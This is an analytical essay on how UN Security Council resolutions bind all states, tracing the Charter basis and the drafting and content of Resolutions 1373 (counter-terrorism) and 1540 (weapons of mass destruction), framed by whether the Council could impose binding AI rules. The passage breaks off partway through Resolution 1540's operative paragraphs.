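# UN Security Council resolutions that make law for all states, and whether they could support binding AI rules

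## How a Security Council decision binds states, and when it counts as legislation

The United Nations Security Council has fifteen member states and the main responsibility within the UN for keeping international peace. Five are permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States), and each can veto a substantive decision. The General Assembly elects the other ten for two-year terms. For most of its history, the Council dealt with particular wars and governments by ordering ceasefires, imposing sanctions and sending peacekeepers. Then, on 28 September 2001, it adopted Resolution 1373, which ordered every state to act against terrorism and to change its laws where necessary. Resolution 1540, adopted on 28 April 2004, required every state to keep weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists and other private groups. Both resolutions bound states whether or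 not they had joined a treaty on the subject.

International lawyers call texts like these legislative resolutions. Such resolutions offer a way around two problems with treaties, which take a long time to negotiate and bind only the states that join. Anyone who wants binding worldwide rules on artificial intelligence faces the same problems, and may wonder whether the Council could do for AI what it did in 2001 and 2004. Answering that requires knowing why a vote among fifteen governments can bind 193 states.

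### Consent given in advance

A state normally takes on an international duty by agreeing to it. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, as quoted in *Security Council Action Under Chapter VII* (Security Council Report, 2008), a treaty creates no obligation for an outside state unless that state expressly accepts the obligation in writing. A state can also avoid being bound by a new rule of customary law, which grows out of the general practice of states, if it objects persistently while the rule is forming (Marschik, *The Security Council as World Legislator*, 2005).

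The standard reply is that Council decisions respect this rule because the UN's members have already consented. The UN Charter is itself a treaty. Article 4 opens membership to states that accept the Charter's obligations, and Article 25 obliges members to "accept and carry out the decisions of the Security Council". A state that joins therefore agrees to carry out the Council's future decisions without knowing what they will be.

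*Legitimatizing UN Security Council as Legislator* (Hou, 2022) reports the view of Hisashi Owada, a former judge of the International Court of Justice, that Article 25 is in theory a general collective agreement to obey the Council, but that in substance no state has consented beforehand to any specific matter. A state also cannot easily revise the agreement later, because amendments to the Charter need ratification by all five permanent members.

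The advance-consent argument works as a matter of form, but it doesn't settle how far the Council's powers go. Article 25 covers decisions made "in accordance with the present Charter", so states that signed the Charter agreed to obey a Council acting within its powers.

### The chain of Charter articles

A Council decision gets its legal force from a few articles of the United Nations Charter, each with a different function.

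Under Article 24, UN members give the Council "primary responsibility" for peace and security and agree that it acts on their behalf. The article also names the chapters of the Charter that contain the Council's specific powers. In an advisory opinion, the International Court of Justice (1971), the UN's principal court, read Article 24 as giving the Council general powers too. The case concerned Namibia, where South Africa had stayed after the General Assembly ended its mandate to govern. The Council had declared South Africa's presence illegal in Resolution 276 (1970), then asked the Court what followed for other states. The Court cited a 1947 statement by the UN Secretary-General that only the purposes and principles in the Charter's first chapter limit the Council's general powers.

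Article 25 obliges UN members to carry out the Council's decisions. The Court held in the same opinion that a decision binds members that voted against it and members with no seat on the Council. It also rejected the argument that Article 25 covers only enforcement under Chapter VII, the part of the Charter on threats to the peace, breaches of the peace and acts of aggression. Articles 48 and 49 already make enforcement decisions binding, so Article 25 would be superfluous if it covered only those.

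France and the United Kingdom disagreed with the Court and told the Council that a decision binds all members only if it rests on a Chapter VII finding. Security Council Report agrees with the Court. It notes that the United Kingdom had argued the opposite before the Court in 1949, in a dispute with Albania, and that the conference that drafted the Charter rejected an amendment to narrow Article 25. The disagreement matters little for Resolutions 1373 and 1540, because the Council adopted both under Chapter VII.

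Under Article 27, a decision of substance needs nine votes out of fifteen, "including the concurring votes of the permanent members". Read literally, that phrase would require all five permanent members to vote yes. South Africa argued for this reading in the Namibia case, since two permanent members had abstained on the resolution asking for the Court's opinion. The Court answered that the Council had long and uniformly treated abstention as no bar to adoption, and that the UN's members generally accepted the practice. A permanent member can therefore veto a resolution only by voting against it, and nine governments can bind 193 states if none of the five votes no. Seven elected members can also block a resolution by withholding their votes, even if all five permanent members support it.

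Before the Council can make recommendations or decide on measures under Chapter VII, Article 39 requires it to find that there is a threat to the peace, that the peace has been broken or that a state has committed aggression. The Charter doesn't define a threat to the peace, so the Council's members make that judgement themselves. Article 2(7) normally bars the UN from intervening in matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction" of a state, but it makes an exception for enforcement measures under Chapter VII. Criminal codes and banking rules are among the most domestic areas of law, so a Council order to rewrite them would be much harder to defend without that exception.

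Article 41 allows the Council to choose measures short of armed force (Article 42 covers force). The measures it lists are breaking off trade, transport, communications and diplomatic relations, but the list is open because it begins with "may include". None of these measures looks much like an order to pass a statute, which is one reason lawyers argue about whether the Charter permits legislative resolutions.

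Under Article 48, the Council determines whether all members must carry out a decision or only some of them. Those members must act both directly and through the international agencies they belong to. Security Council Report notes that the Charter refers to states rather than governments. The duty therefore extends to parliaments and courts, and a state is still in breach if its legislature blocks a bill needed to comply.

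Article 103 provides that if a member's Charter obligations conflict with its obligations under any other international agreement, the Charter obligations prevail. Wood and Sthoeger (2022), in *The Legal Nature of the Security Council*, call the article the cornerstone of the Charter's collective security system, and the Lockerbie litigation of 1992 shows why. The United States and Britain wanted Libya to hand over two men suspected of bombing an airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland. Libya claimed the right to try them itself under the Montreal Convention, a treaty on crimes against aircraft. The Council had meanwhile adopted Resolution 748 against Libya. At a preliminary stage of the case, the International Court of Justice held that the duty to carry out that resolution prevailed over the parties' duties under the Convention.

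According to a study group of the International Law Commission, the UN body of legal experts, a treaty that conflicts with a Charter obligation survives, because Article 103 sets a rule aside only to the extent of the conflict. The group added that Charter obligations may prevail over custom too. It is widely accepted that Article 103 doesn't override *jus cogens*, the small set of norms from which no state may depart. Domestic and regional courts have also found limits. The Court of Justice of the European Union, for example, has applied EU law alone when reviewing EU measures that implement Council sanctions, whatever the Charter might require. A Council decision can therefore bind a state internationally even if a domestic or European court strikes down the rule meant to carry it out.

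Articles 24 and 25 don't bind states outside the UN, as the Court accepted in 1971. From the 1970s the Council increasingly addressed its orders to "all states" anyway, and Switzerland, then a non-member, insisted that its cooperation with sanctions was voluntary. The problem has nearly disappeared now that the UN has 193 members.

### Which words bind

Not every sentence of a resolution is law. A resolution has a preamble followed by numbered operative paragraphs, and each operative paragraph has to be read separately to determine whether it is binding.

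According to Security Council Report, some have promoted a drafting practice since around 1990 for resolutions meant to bind. Such a resolution should contain a finding under Article 39, the phrase "acting under Chapter VII", and the verb "decides" in the relevant operative paragraphs. The Council did not use the Chapter VII phrase when it sent forces to Korea in 1950. The phrase first appeared in an April 1968 draft on Southern Rhodesia, the British colony whose white minority government had declared independence, and was kept in Resolution 253 as part of a compromise.

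Whether a resolution binds states usually depends more on its verbs than on whether it cites Chapter VII. "Decides that all States shall" creates a duty, while "urges" and "invites" do not, even in a Chapter VII resolution. In 2007, for example, the Council acted under Chapter VII but only urged the parties in Côte d'Ivoire to cooperate with its sanctions experts. Resolution 1695 (2006) on North Korea's missiles doesn't mention Chapter VII, largely because China opposed including it. Yet in that resolution the Council "requires" all member states to prevent transfers of missile technology, and several Council members spoke of the text as binding.

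"Calls upon" can be binding, though diplomats often use it for something softer than an order. In the Namibia case, the International Court of Justice held that paragraph 5 of Resolution 276, which "calls upon" all states to refrain from certain dealings with South Africa, was binding. South Africa's side had argued that such language only exhorts. The Court's test was to look at the terms of the resolution, the discussions that led to it, the Charter provisions invoked and any other circumstances that help to show the legal consequences.

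Hou prefers a strict rule under which a provision satisfies the binding element of legislation only if it uses the word "decides" under a Chapter VII heading. Hou gives the political reason that diplomats know which words are unambiguous, so they leave them out only when they couldn't agree to be bound. This seems right about how careful drafters behave, and the rule is good for identifying the binding duties in Resolutions 1373 and 1540. But it is too narrow as a general account of what binds states, because it doesn't fit the Namibia opinion.

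In a case brought by Al-Jedda, a man whom British forces had detained in Iraq, the European Court of Human Rights held that judges should presume the Council doesn't intend to make states breach fundamental human rights. If a resolution is ambiguous, the Court chooses the reading that avoids such a breach. It would expect "clear and explicit language" if the Council meant otherwise.

### Orders about one conflict at a time

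The Council issued many binding orders before 2001, and many applied to all states. Some bound only the parties to a war. In 1948, as Wood and Sthoeger recount in *The UN Security Council and International Law*, the Council ordered a ceasefire in Palestine under Article 40, which covers provisional measures. But in 1977 it required all states to observe an arms embargo against South Africa. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, it ordered states to cut off trade with Iraq, and after the war it imposed disarmament duties on Iraq, settled the border with Kuwait and created a compensation commission. In 1993 Resolution 827 set up a criminal tribunal for the former Yugoslavia and obliged all states to take "any measures necessary under their domestic law" to cooperate with it.

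That last order looks much like legislation, and some scholars called both it and the Iraq measures that. Marschik distinguishes them from legislation because, until 2001, even the Council's boldest acts were directly linked to a conflict in a particular territory and aimed to restore peace there. Every state had to help the Yugoslavia tribunal, but the tribunal dealt only with crimes from one set of wars. The trade embargo likewise bound every state in its dealings with Iraq but set no rule for responding to later invasions by other states.

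People inside the system saw it this way at the time. The appeals chamber of the Yugoslavia tribunal wrote in 1995 that the UN had no legislature in the technical sense. Michael Wood, a British international lawyer, wrote in 1998 that the Council "does not lay down new rules of general application". In a later book, Wood and Sthoeger say that sentence accurately described practice in the 1990s but never stated a legal limit.

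### What makes a resolution legislative

In *The Security Council Starts Legislating*, Szasz (2002) points out that Resolution 1373 was the first time the Council had used Chapter VII to order all states to take or refrain from specified actions in a context that went beyond disciplining a particular country.

*The Security Council as World Legislature* (Talmon 2005) defines international legislation by the general and abstract duties it imposes. A single event may prompt these duties, but the Council phrases them neutrally, they apply to an indefinite number of cases, and they usually have no time limit. Resolution 1390 (2002) is a sanction against named targets, because it requires all states to freeze the assets of Osama bin Laden, al-Qaeda, the Taliban and their associates. Resolution 1373, adopted a few months earlier, uses nearly the same words but covers anyone who commits terrorist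 acts, attempts them or helps with them, including groups that nobody had heard of in 2001.

Talmon also rejects two tests for whether a resolution counts as legislation. The first is whether it forces states to pass domestic laws. Ordinary sanctions often do that too, since a government may need a statute before it can stop its own citizens from trading. The second is whether it reaches individuals, but the Council had been imposing travel bans and asset freezes on particular people since the mid-1990s.

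Hou refines the test by separating the states that must act from the people or things they must act against. Both must be open-ended. Resolution 1540 passes because it orders every state not to help non-state actors seeking weapons of mass destruction, and defines a non-state actor as any person or entity not acting under the lawful authority of a state. Resolution 1267 (1999) also binds all states, but it fails the test because the assets to be frozen belong to the Taliban and a committee keeps the list. When a duty has no human target, as in Hou's example of climate change, only the first half of the test applies. The scholar Hugh Breakey would count a resolution as legislative whenever the states that must act are unspecified. Hou's version is better, because Breakey's would include most sanctions of the past fifty years, and the term would no longer identify a new kind of resolution.

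Another element is that the Council makes the rule unilaterally. No state signs or ratifies it, and the duty takes effect at once. Marschik argues that general legislation displaces both the freedom of each state to decide whether a norm will bind it and the legal equality of the states that create the norm. Sanctions resolutions are also unilateral, but legislation sets general and permanent rules, which states had always made by treaty or custom, where each of them had a say.

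Scholars still disagree about which borderline resolutions count as legislation. Hou includes those that created the Yugoslavia and Rwanda tribunals, which is hard to reconcile with Hou's own test, since each tribunal dealt with one set of atrocities. Talmon includes two resolutions on the International Criminal Court, from 2002 and 2003. The Council asked the court to defer cases for twelve months against personnel in UN-authorised operations from states that had not joined the court's founding treaty, and obliged UN members to do nothing inconsistent with that request. Those duties were general and abstract, but they lasted for a year at a time.

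Whether they belong depends on how much the missing time limit matters. Smit Duijzentkunst (2008), in *Interpretation of legislative Security Council resolutions*, describes the obligations in Resolutions 1373 and 1540 as unlimited in both space and time. Talmon is slightly more cautious about time, noting that in principle every Council measure lasts only until it has achieved its purpose. A sanctions regime can reach that point when its target gives way, but nobody can say when the fight against terrorism or the spread of weapons will be over. The difference matters because a rule that lapses after twelve months needs fresh votes to continue, while an open-ended one stays in force until the Council acts to end it. The lack of a time limit should therefore be part of the definition, and by that definition the Council had legislated twice by 2005, in Resolutions 1373 and 1540.

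## Resolution 1373: counter-terrorism duties adopted in a five-minute meeting

Before September 2001, terrorism as a general subject belonged to the UN General Assembly, mostly to its legal committee. *Before and After* (Rostow 2002) describes how slowly the work went. Governments negotiated treaties against specific crimes that terrorists commit, such as hostage-taking and attacks on aircraft, and most of these treaties avoid the word "terrorism". Since 1972, the year of the killings at the Munich Olympics, governments had also tried and failed to define terrorism, because some wanted to exempt people fighting a foreign occupation or seeking national liberation. In February 2001, a Malaysian delegate speaking for the Organization of the Islamic Conference was still asking for a definition that made this distinction.

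Before Resolution 1373, the Security Council had given binding orders about terrorism only in particular cases, such as the Taliban sanctions of Resolution 1267. When it addressed terrorism in general in Resolution 1269, in October 1999, it used the softer "calls upon", as Grodin points out in *Making the World Safe for Democracy*.

### From 11 to 28 September

On 12 September 2001, the day after the attacks on New York and Washington, the Council adopted Resolution 1368. It condemned the attacks, reaffirmed the right of self-defence and called on states to "redouble their efforts" against terrorism, but it did not require them to change their laws.

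The United States then drafted a much stronger text. According to *Law-Making by the Security Council in Areas of Counter-Terrorism* (Mirzaei Yengejeh, 2016), a doctoral thesis critical of the Council, American diplomats gave the draft to the other permanent members only a few days before the vote. The Council's members had little time to consult their governments, and nobody consulted the rest of the UN. The drafters could work quickly because they copied several clauses from the 1999 convention on terrorist financing. Grodin cites Eric Rosand, a US State Department adviser, for the view that the sponsors also left out definitions to avoid a long and divisive debate.

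The Council voted on the evening of Friday 28 September. The official record, the UN Security Council's *4385th meeting* (2001), is two pages long. The French ambassador, who held the presidency, opened the meeting at 9.55 p.m. and referred members to a draft prepared in their "prior consultations". He asked whether anyone objected to a vote, counted fifteen raised hands and closed the meeting at 10 p.m. (A press release, the United Nations' *Security Council Unanimously Adopts Wide-Ranging Anti-Terrorism Resolution* (2001), puts the meeting at 10.50 to 10.53 p.m., but it isn't an official record.)

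The Council often settles a text in private and meets in public only to vote, so the meeting's length is less of a problem than the lack of speeches. No member made one before or after the vote, which Mirzaei Yengejeh calls unusual, so no government put on record what it thought it was agreeing to. The test from the Namibia case relies partly on the Council's discussions of a resolution, and there are no public ones for this resolution.

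Rostow was general counsel of the US mission to the UN when he wrote about the vote. He thought the Council was able to adopt such a text because of the immediate pressure of the attacks, and he suspected that it might not have been able to a few weeks later.

### What the resolution orders

The preamble of the UN Security Council's *Resolution 1373* (2001) makes the finding that Chapter VII requires. It describes the attacks of 11 September 2001, "like any act of international terrorism", as a threat to international peace and security. The finding therefore covers a type of conduct, wherever and whenever it happens.

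Operative paragraph 1, which begins "Decides that all States shall", requires states to prevent and suppress the financing of terrorist acts. They must make it a crime to wilfully provide or collect funds, intending or knowing that the money will be used for such acts. They must freeze "without delay" the assets of people who commit, attempt or facilitate terrorist acts, and of the companies and agents connected with them. They must also forbid anyone on their territory, and their own nationals abroad, to make funds or financial services available to those people.

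Paragraph 2 uses the same binding verb for a wide range of other duties. A state may not give terrorists any support, "active or passive", and must suppress recruitment and cut off their supply of weapons. It must deny safe haven to those who finance, plan, support or commit terrorist acts, stop them from using its territory against other states, and bring them to justice. It must treat terrorist acts as serious crimes in domestic law, with punishments to match. It must give other states "the greatest measure of assistance" in criminal investigations into the financing or support of terrorism. It must also prevent the movement of terrorists with effective border controls and safeguards against forged passports and identity papers.

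Some of these duties were older than the resolution. Its preamble recalls the principle, declared by the General Assembly in 1970, that no state may organise or assist terrorist acts in another state, or tolerate activities on its own soil aimed at such acts. The Council added detailed instructions about criminal law, banking and borders.

Paragraph 3 only "calls upon" states to exchange operational information faster, cooperate through bilateral and multilateral agreements, and join the terrorism treaties, including the one on financing, as soon as possible. It also calls upon them to check, before granting refugee status, that an asylum-seeker has not taken part in terrorism, and not to accept political motives as a reason for refusing extradition. "Calls upon" can bind in some contexts, but it's hard to read it that way here. The drafters began two paragraphs with "decides" and the third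 with a different verb, and the natural explanation is that they meant something different. As Grodin notes, the text mentions human rights only in this weaker part, in the clause on refugees.

Paragraph 6 contains both a decision and a request. The Council "decides" to establish a committee of all its members, later known as the Counter-Terrorism Committee (CTC), to monitor what states do, but "calls upon" states to report to it within 90 days, by 27 December 2001. On this wording, the duty to change the law is firmer than the duty to report, although commentators often describe the reports as compulsory. A request is also difficult to ignore when it comes from a committee on which all five permanent members sit.

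### What the Council took from the 1999 Convention, and what it left out

The General Assembly had adopted the *International Convention for the Suppression of the Financing of Terrorism* (1999) less than two years earlier. The convention needed twenty-two ratifications to take effect, but the Dutch Treaty Database lists only four by 28 September 2001: Botswana, Sri Lanka, the United Kingdom and Uzbekistan. It was therefore not yet binding on any state when the Council voted that night.

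According to the register, only Britain among the fifteen governments that voted for Resolution 1373 had ratified the Convention by then, and ten had not signed it. The United States ratified in June 2002 and China in April 2006. These governments imposed on every state, including their own, duties that most of them had not yet accepted by treaty. This probably shows both that the treaty process was too slow and that the members hadn't finished checking what the duties would mean for their own laws.

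The clearest borrowing is the definition of the crime. Both texts describe a person who wilfully provides or collects funds, by any means, directly or indirectly, intending or knowing that they will be used for certain acts. The clauses on assisting criminal investigations are also nearly identical.

The Convention and Resolution 1373 differ on what the money is for. Article 2 of the Convention covers offences in earlier treaties listed in an annex, such as those on hijacking and hostage-taking, and has a general clause on acts meant to kill or seriously injure civilians in order to intimidate a population or put pressure on a government or an international organisation. Resolution 1373 uses only the words "terrorist acts" and does not define them. Mirzaei Yengejeh concludes that the resolution's offence is broader than the Convention's. That comparison considers only the annexed treaties,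 but the conclusion still holds when the general clause is included, because an undefined term can cover acts that fall under neither.

The Convention also lets a state that hasn't joined one of the annexed treaties declare that the Convention will apply to it as if that treaty weren't in the annex. The resolution has no such clause, and Mirzaei Yengejeh argues that it therefore bound all states to the commitments in those treaties. This goes too far, since the resolution never mentions the annex and only asks states to join the terrorism treaties. But a state can no longer claim that it has no obligations over the financing of hijackings because it never joined the hijacking treaty.

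Asset freezing changed just as much. Under Article 8 of the Convention, states freeze funds used or set aside for an offence, along with the proceeds, in accordance with their "domestic legal principles" and without harming third parties who acted in good faith. Under the resolution, they freeze all the funds and other assets of the person involved, whether or not any of the money is connected to an attack, and the text makes no exception for expenses such as rent or legal fees. If a man sends a tenth of his savings to a bomber, states must freeze all his savings under the resolution, but only that tenth under the Convention.

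Several other protections disappeared:

- Article 3 leaves most purely domestic cases outside the Convention. The resolution has no such limit, even though the finding in its preamble refers to *international* terrorism.
- Article 15 allows a state to refuse extradition or legal assistance if it has substantial grounds to believe that the real purpose is to punish someone for race, religion, nationality, ethnic origin or political opinion.
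- Article 17 guarantees fair treatment, including rights under international human rights law, to anyone in custody or facing proceedings under the Convention.
- Article 20 commits the parties to respect each other's sovereign equality and to stay out of each other's domestic affairs.
- Article 24 sends disputes about the Convention to arbitration and then to the International Court of Justice, unless a state has opted out.

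The Convention goes further than the resolution in some respects. It has rules on which state may prosecute, obliges a state to put a suspect on trial if it doesn't extradite, and forbids governments to refuse legal assistance on grounds of bank secrecy. It also rules out treating the financing of terrorism as a political offence, while the resolution only "calls upon" states to act on this. Mirzaei Yengejeh asks why the Council would urge states to join the Convention if the Council's own rules override conflicting treaties anyway. A good part of the answer is that the Council had ordered states to bring financiers to justice and to help one another do it, but the legal rules for doing so were in the Convention.

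### No definition and no end date

Since the resolution doesn't define terrorism, each government decides what its new criminal law covers. Rostow presents the lack of a definition as an advantage, because the Council could work on raising states' capacity to fight terrorism while other bodies kept arguing over what the word meant. On 1 October 2001, three days after the vote, Secretary-General Kofi Annan urged the General Assembly to agree on a comprehensive convention. In late autumn he tried in person to bring governments together, but failed, and in 2016 Mirzaei Yengejeh described the disagreement as still unresolved.

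So the Council got its fast vote by leaving terrorism undefined, although everything else in the text depends on the definition. "Criminalize", "freeze" and "deny safe haven" are strict orders, but a state can narrow or widen them all by changing one definition in its own law. A government can leave out an armed movement it sympathises with, or call its opponents terrorists and justify jailing them by citing a binding duty to punish terrorism severely. Kim Scheppele of Princeton University, whom Grodin quotes, found that national definitions came to "reflect the political programs of the individual states". Cooperation suffers too, because a state asked for evidence against a suspect may not agree that the case involves terrorism.

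In Resolution 1566, adopted in October 2004, the Council described the kind of acts it meant, in terms close to the Convention's general clause. But it didn't order states to write that description into their laws.

The resolution also has no expiry date, and it contains no provision ending its duties once the Convention is in force. Mirzaei Yengejeh considers whether it was a stopgap, meant to make the financing of terrorism a crime everywhere until the Convention was ready, and finds some support for this in the call to join the Convention. The Convention took effect on 10 April 2002 and now has 191 parties, according to the Nuclear Energy Agency's page on it, but the resolution still applies alongside it. Most states are therefore bound by two sets of rules on the same subject, with different definitions and safeguards.

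If the resolution had included an expiry date, members could have used the renewal vote to ask for a definition of terrorism or for some of the missing protections. Its duties are still in force twenty-five years later, although the agreement behind them might not have lasted through the autumn of 2001 if Rostow was right about the timing.

### Iran before and after the vote

Iran is a useful example because it had no seat on the Council in 2001 and had not signed the Convention. Suppose a man in Tehran was collecting money that summer for an armed group abroad that had no link to the Taliban or Osama bin Laden.

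Before 28 September, Iran had to apply the Council's sanctions on the Taliban and bin Laden, but these didn't cover this man. Resolutions 1269 and 1368 encouraged Iran to cooperate against terrorism but did not require it to act against him. The 1970 principle barred Iran from knowingly tolerating organised preparations for terrorist acts in another state, but let it decide how to comply. Unless some other treaty applied, no international rule required Iran to have a law against terrorist fundraising or to block his bank account.

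Suppose a man in Iran was raising money for a group. If the group's acts were terrorist, Resolution 1373 required Iran, from 28 September 2001, to make his fundraising a serious crime, freeze his assets, forbid its banks to serve him and bring him to justice. Iran also had to help foreign prosecutors who were investigating the financing, and the Council asked it to report on its new measures by 27 December. Iran had not voted for the resolution and could not attach conditions to it. But if the Iranian government regarded the group as a liberation movement, it would say that none of these duties arose, and the resolution contains no definition of terrorism that could be used to contradict it.

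Iran finally joined the Convention on 29 October 2025, with conditions recorded in the Dutch Treaty Database. Citing the right of peoples under foreign occupation to self-determination, it declared that its Supreme National Security Council would designate who is a terrorist. It added that Article 6 of the Convention, which rules out political and religious justifications, could not limit this right to self-determination. It also excluded the annexed treaties it had not joined and refused compulsory arbitration. In October and November 2026, Germany, Switzerland, Finland, the United Kingdom, Austria and the United States objected to some of these reservations. The United States called three of them incompatible with the Convention's purpose.

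A treaty permits this kind of open dispute, in which a state declares its terms and others reject them. Under Resolution 1373, Iran could not make a reservation, so other governments had none to object to. But Iran had not needed a reservation about who is a terrorist, because the resolution had let it decide that for itself for twenty-four years.

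## Resolution 1540: weapons controls negotiated with the states they would bind

No government publicly explained its vote on Resolution 1373. The Council legislated again in April 2004, with Resolution 1540 on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. The drafting took seven months, and more than 45 governments commented on the text at an open meeting before the vote. There is therefore far more evidence of what Resolution 1540 means, though states outside the Council changed less of it than one might expect from the number of speakers.

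### The gap the sponsors named

Three treaties cover these weapons: the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) of 1968, the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993. Ahlström's *United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540* explains that governments wrote them mainly to stop weapons from spreading among states. They also deal with private people to some extent. The nuclear powers in the NPT promise not to hand weapons to "any recipient whatsoever", and the chemical convention obliges its parties to pass criminal laws against individuals. But the treaties only partly cover missiles and the trade in equipment and ingredients, and they bind only their parties. Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst's *Terrorism and Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004) lists about 189 parties to the NPT, 164 to the chemical convention and 151 to the biological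 one, when the UN had 191 members. India, Israel and Pakistan were outside the NPT, and North Korea had announced its withdrawal.

At first, governments thought of private groups mostly as buyers or users of such weapons. The religious sect Aum Shinrikyo had released nerve gas on the Tokyo metro in 1995, and al-Qaeda was known to want weapons of this kind. Then in 2003 it emerged that Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani nuclear scientist, had been running a private network that sold nuclear technology. The United States and its partners stopped a German-owned ship carrying one of the network's shipments, centrifuge parts from a Malaysian factory, to Libya. *Arms control and non-proliferation*, from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), calls the evidence of this grey market a catalyst for the resolution.

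Pakistan's ambassador, Munir Akram, told the Council that existing treaties already prescribed most of the necessary laws. His point was fair for chemical weapons but weaker for nuclear and biological weapons. Amending the treaties on those would probably have taken years. The General Assembly's talks on a nuclear terrorism treaty had also stalled. They later revived and produced a convention in April 2005, a year after Resolution 1540, but it took seven years to negotiate and deals only with nuclear terrorism.

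### From two governments to fifteen

In September 2003, US President George W. Bush asked the Council for a resolution requiring states to criminalise the spread of these weapons, control exports strictly and secure dangerous materials. According to *Security Council Resolution 1540* (Datan, 2005), Britain had already suggested to its EU partners early that year that the Council set up a counter-proliferation committee, drawing on the experience of the Counter-Terrorism Committee.

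The United States and Britain worked together on the first versions of the resolution, then brought in the other three permanent members. Russia had an informal draft of its own. The five circulated a draft among themselves in October 2003. The elected members did not formally receive a text until March 2004, though copies had already circulated informally among diplomats, reporters and campaigners. Disarmament groups lobbied for a public session, and Canada, Mexico, New Zealand, South Africa, Sweden and Switzerland formally requested one.

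The Council held it on 22 April. According to the record of the morning session, the UN Security Council's *4950th meeting* (2004), the German president of the Council asked speakers to keep to four minutes because more than a quarter of the UN's members wanted to speak. The first speaker, Lauro Baja of the Philippines, said that "those who are bound should be heard" and pointed out that his country produced no such weapons but would have the same obligations as countries that did.

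Six days later the Council voted 15 to 0 for a text sponsored by France, the Philippines, Romania, Russia, Spain, the United Kingdom and the United States. Thirteen members then explained their votes, as the UN Security Council's *4956th meeting* (2004) records. Pakistan had told the open debate that nothing justified adopting the text under Chapter VII. Akram now said that the sponsors' three revisions of the draft had enabled Pakistan to support it.

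### What the bargaining changed

The most important deletion was the word "interdict". In 2003 the United States launched the Proliferation Security Initiative, a group of governments that agreed to stop and search vessels and aircraft suspected of carrying these weapons. The December drafts of the resolution called on all states to "prevent, and if necessary interdict, shipments" of the weapons, within the limits of international law. China objected, and the word was gone from the draft of 24 March. Datan notes that China was the last permanent member to agree to the text, and only after this change.

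Operative paragraph 10 now "calls upon" states to take "cooperative action to prevent illicit trafficking". On the day of the vote, the US delegate still cited the resolution when he urged countries to "stop, impede, intercept" such traffic, and he praised the Initiative in the same speech. But the paragraph doesn't order states to act, and any action they take under it must respect international law, so it gives no state a new right to board a foreign ship. Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst read it the same way.

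So a state with a veto won the most important change, at about the time the elected members first formally saw the draft. Brazil, an elected member without a veto, circulated a paper on 8 April proposing to replace the word "non-proliferation" with language about denying private groups access to weapons. The sponsors discussed the paper but didn't adopt its approach. Brazil then proposed amendments on 20 April, and complained two days later that only a few of the proposals before the Council had reached the revised text.

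Spain defended the term "non-proliferation" because states can spread weapons too, including to private groups. Brazil's wording would have kept the resolution closer to the threat that everyone agreed on, while the sponsors' wording supports the much wider controls in paragraph 3. Brazil had more success on a smaller point. It wanted national legislatures to keep their independence when carrying out the duty to pass laws, and the final text has states acting "in accordance with their national procedures".

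#### Chapter VII and the fear of force

Brazil and Algeria argued that the Council didn't need to invoke Chapter VII, since Article 25 of the Charter already makes its decisions binding. The International Court of Justice had taken a similar view in the Namibia case. If the reference to Chapter VII had to stay, the two states wanted it to cover only the first three operative paragraphs. The sponsors had tried something similar themselves. Datan's comparison of drafts shows that on 19 December the words "Acting under Chapter VII" preceded only two paragraphs, on national laws and domestic controls. By January the words covered the whole operative part, and this did not change afterward.

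Many delegations feared that the resolution would implicitly permit the use of force. A year earlier, the United States and Britain had invaded Iraq, relying on a reading of Resolution 1441 that other Council members rejected. Pakistan objected to the phrase "to combat by all means" in the draft's preamble, and Cuba feared that some power would treat the text as advance authorisation to use force.

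The British delegate replied that the resolution did not authorise enforcement action against states, or against private groups in another country's territory, and that any such action "would require a new Council decision". The US delegate said the resolution was "not about enforcement". Spain and Germany agreed. Chile asked the sponsors to write this assurance into the text, but they did not. The phrase that had worried Pakistan also stayed in.

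The assurance still has legal weight. Under the test from the Namibia case, the discussions leading to a resolution help to show its legal effect, and several sponsors gave the same assurance on the record. The text also lacks "all necessary means", the formula the Council often uses when it authorises force. Paragraph 11 does mention "further decisions which may be required", but the Council would have to vote on those. Datan thinks political realities are a better guarantee than legal argument.

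#### The committee's time limit

The United States at first resisted any follow-up body and accepted the committee in its final form only about two weeks before the vote. The draft of 15 April gave the committee six months. Canada warned that such a short term could handicap it, Russia wanted at least a year, and Britain, Germany, Chile and the EU asked for two. The final text limited the term to "no longer than two years". Pakistan, which had called the committee unnecessary, welcomed the limit.

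The limit applied only to the committee. Switzerland had asked for the measures to be provisional and open to review after a certain period, and Algeria wanted the resolution to call for a treaty that would govern the subject instead. The Council accepted neither request. Germany hoped that the committee and the resolution would both have fulfilled their task after two years, but nothing in the text ends states' duties.

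#### Promises about treaties

Parties to the weapons treaties worried that the Council would rewrite them, and non-parties worried that it would force them to join. The sponsors addressed the first concern in paragraph 5, discussed below. France and the United States addressed the second by saying that the resolution would not force any state into a treaty it had chosen not to join, and Pakistan obtained wording to match. The EU instead wanted the resolution to ask all states to promote the treaties, whether or not they were parties. Pakistan's version prevailed, which is why paragraph 8 oddly calls on states to promote the "universal adoption" of treaties "to which they are parties".

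Pakistan also welcomed the addition of "henceforth" to the preamble, which it read as a guarantee that the resolution would not apply to earlier events. It probably wanted that guarantee because the Khan affair had come to light only months before.

Countries without nuclear weapons wanted a commitment to disarmament as well. They got a reference to it added to the preamble before the open debate and a second one afterwards, but nothing in the operative part. Datan suspects the American and British drafters left disarmament out at first so they could concede it later.

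Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst conclude that the open meeting led to very few amendments and that the real negotiations took place behind closed doors. That seems right about the draft's main structure, but the consultations as a whole lengthened the committee's term and added several assurances to the text. The public record also now limits what the sponsors can plausibly claim the resolution allows.

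### Operative paragraphs 1 to 5

Pakistan asked for the main paragraphs beginning with "decides" to be grouped at the front, so that readers could see where the binding part ended. The change seems to have been made very late. A press release on the vote, the United Nations' *Security Council Decides All States Shall Act to Prevent Proliferation* (2004), still has the paragraph on the committee as number 9 and the treaty clause as number 11. They are paragraphs 4 and 5 in the final text, the UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540 (2004)* (2004).

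Paragraph 1 forbids states to give "any form of support" to non-state actors that try to develop, acquire, make, possess, move or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or their means of delivery. The ban is unqualified, and a state can comply simply by not helping.

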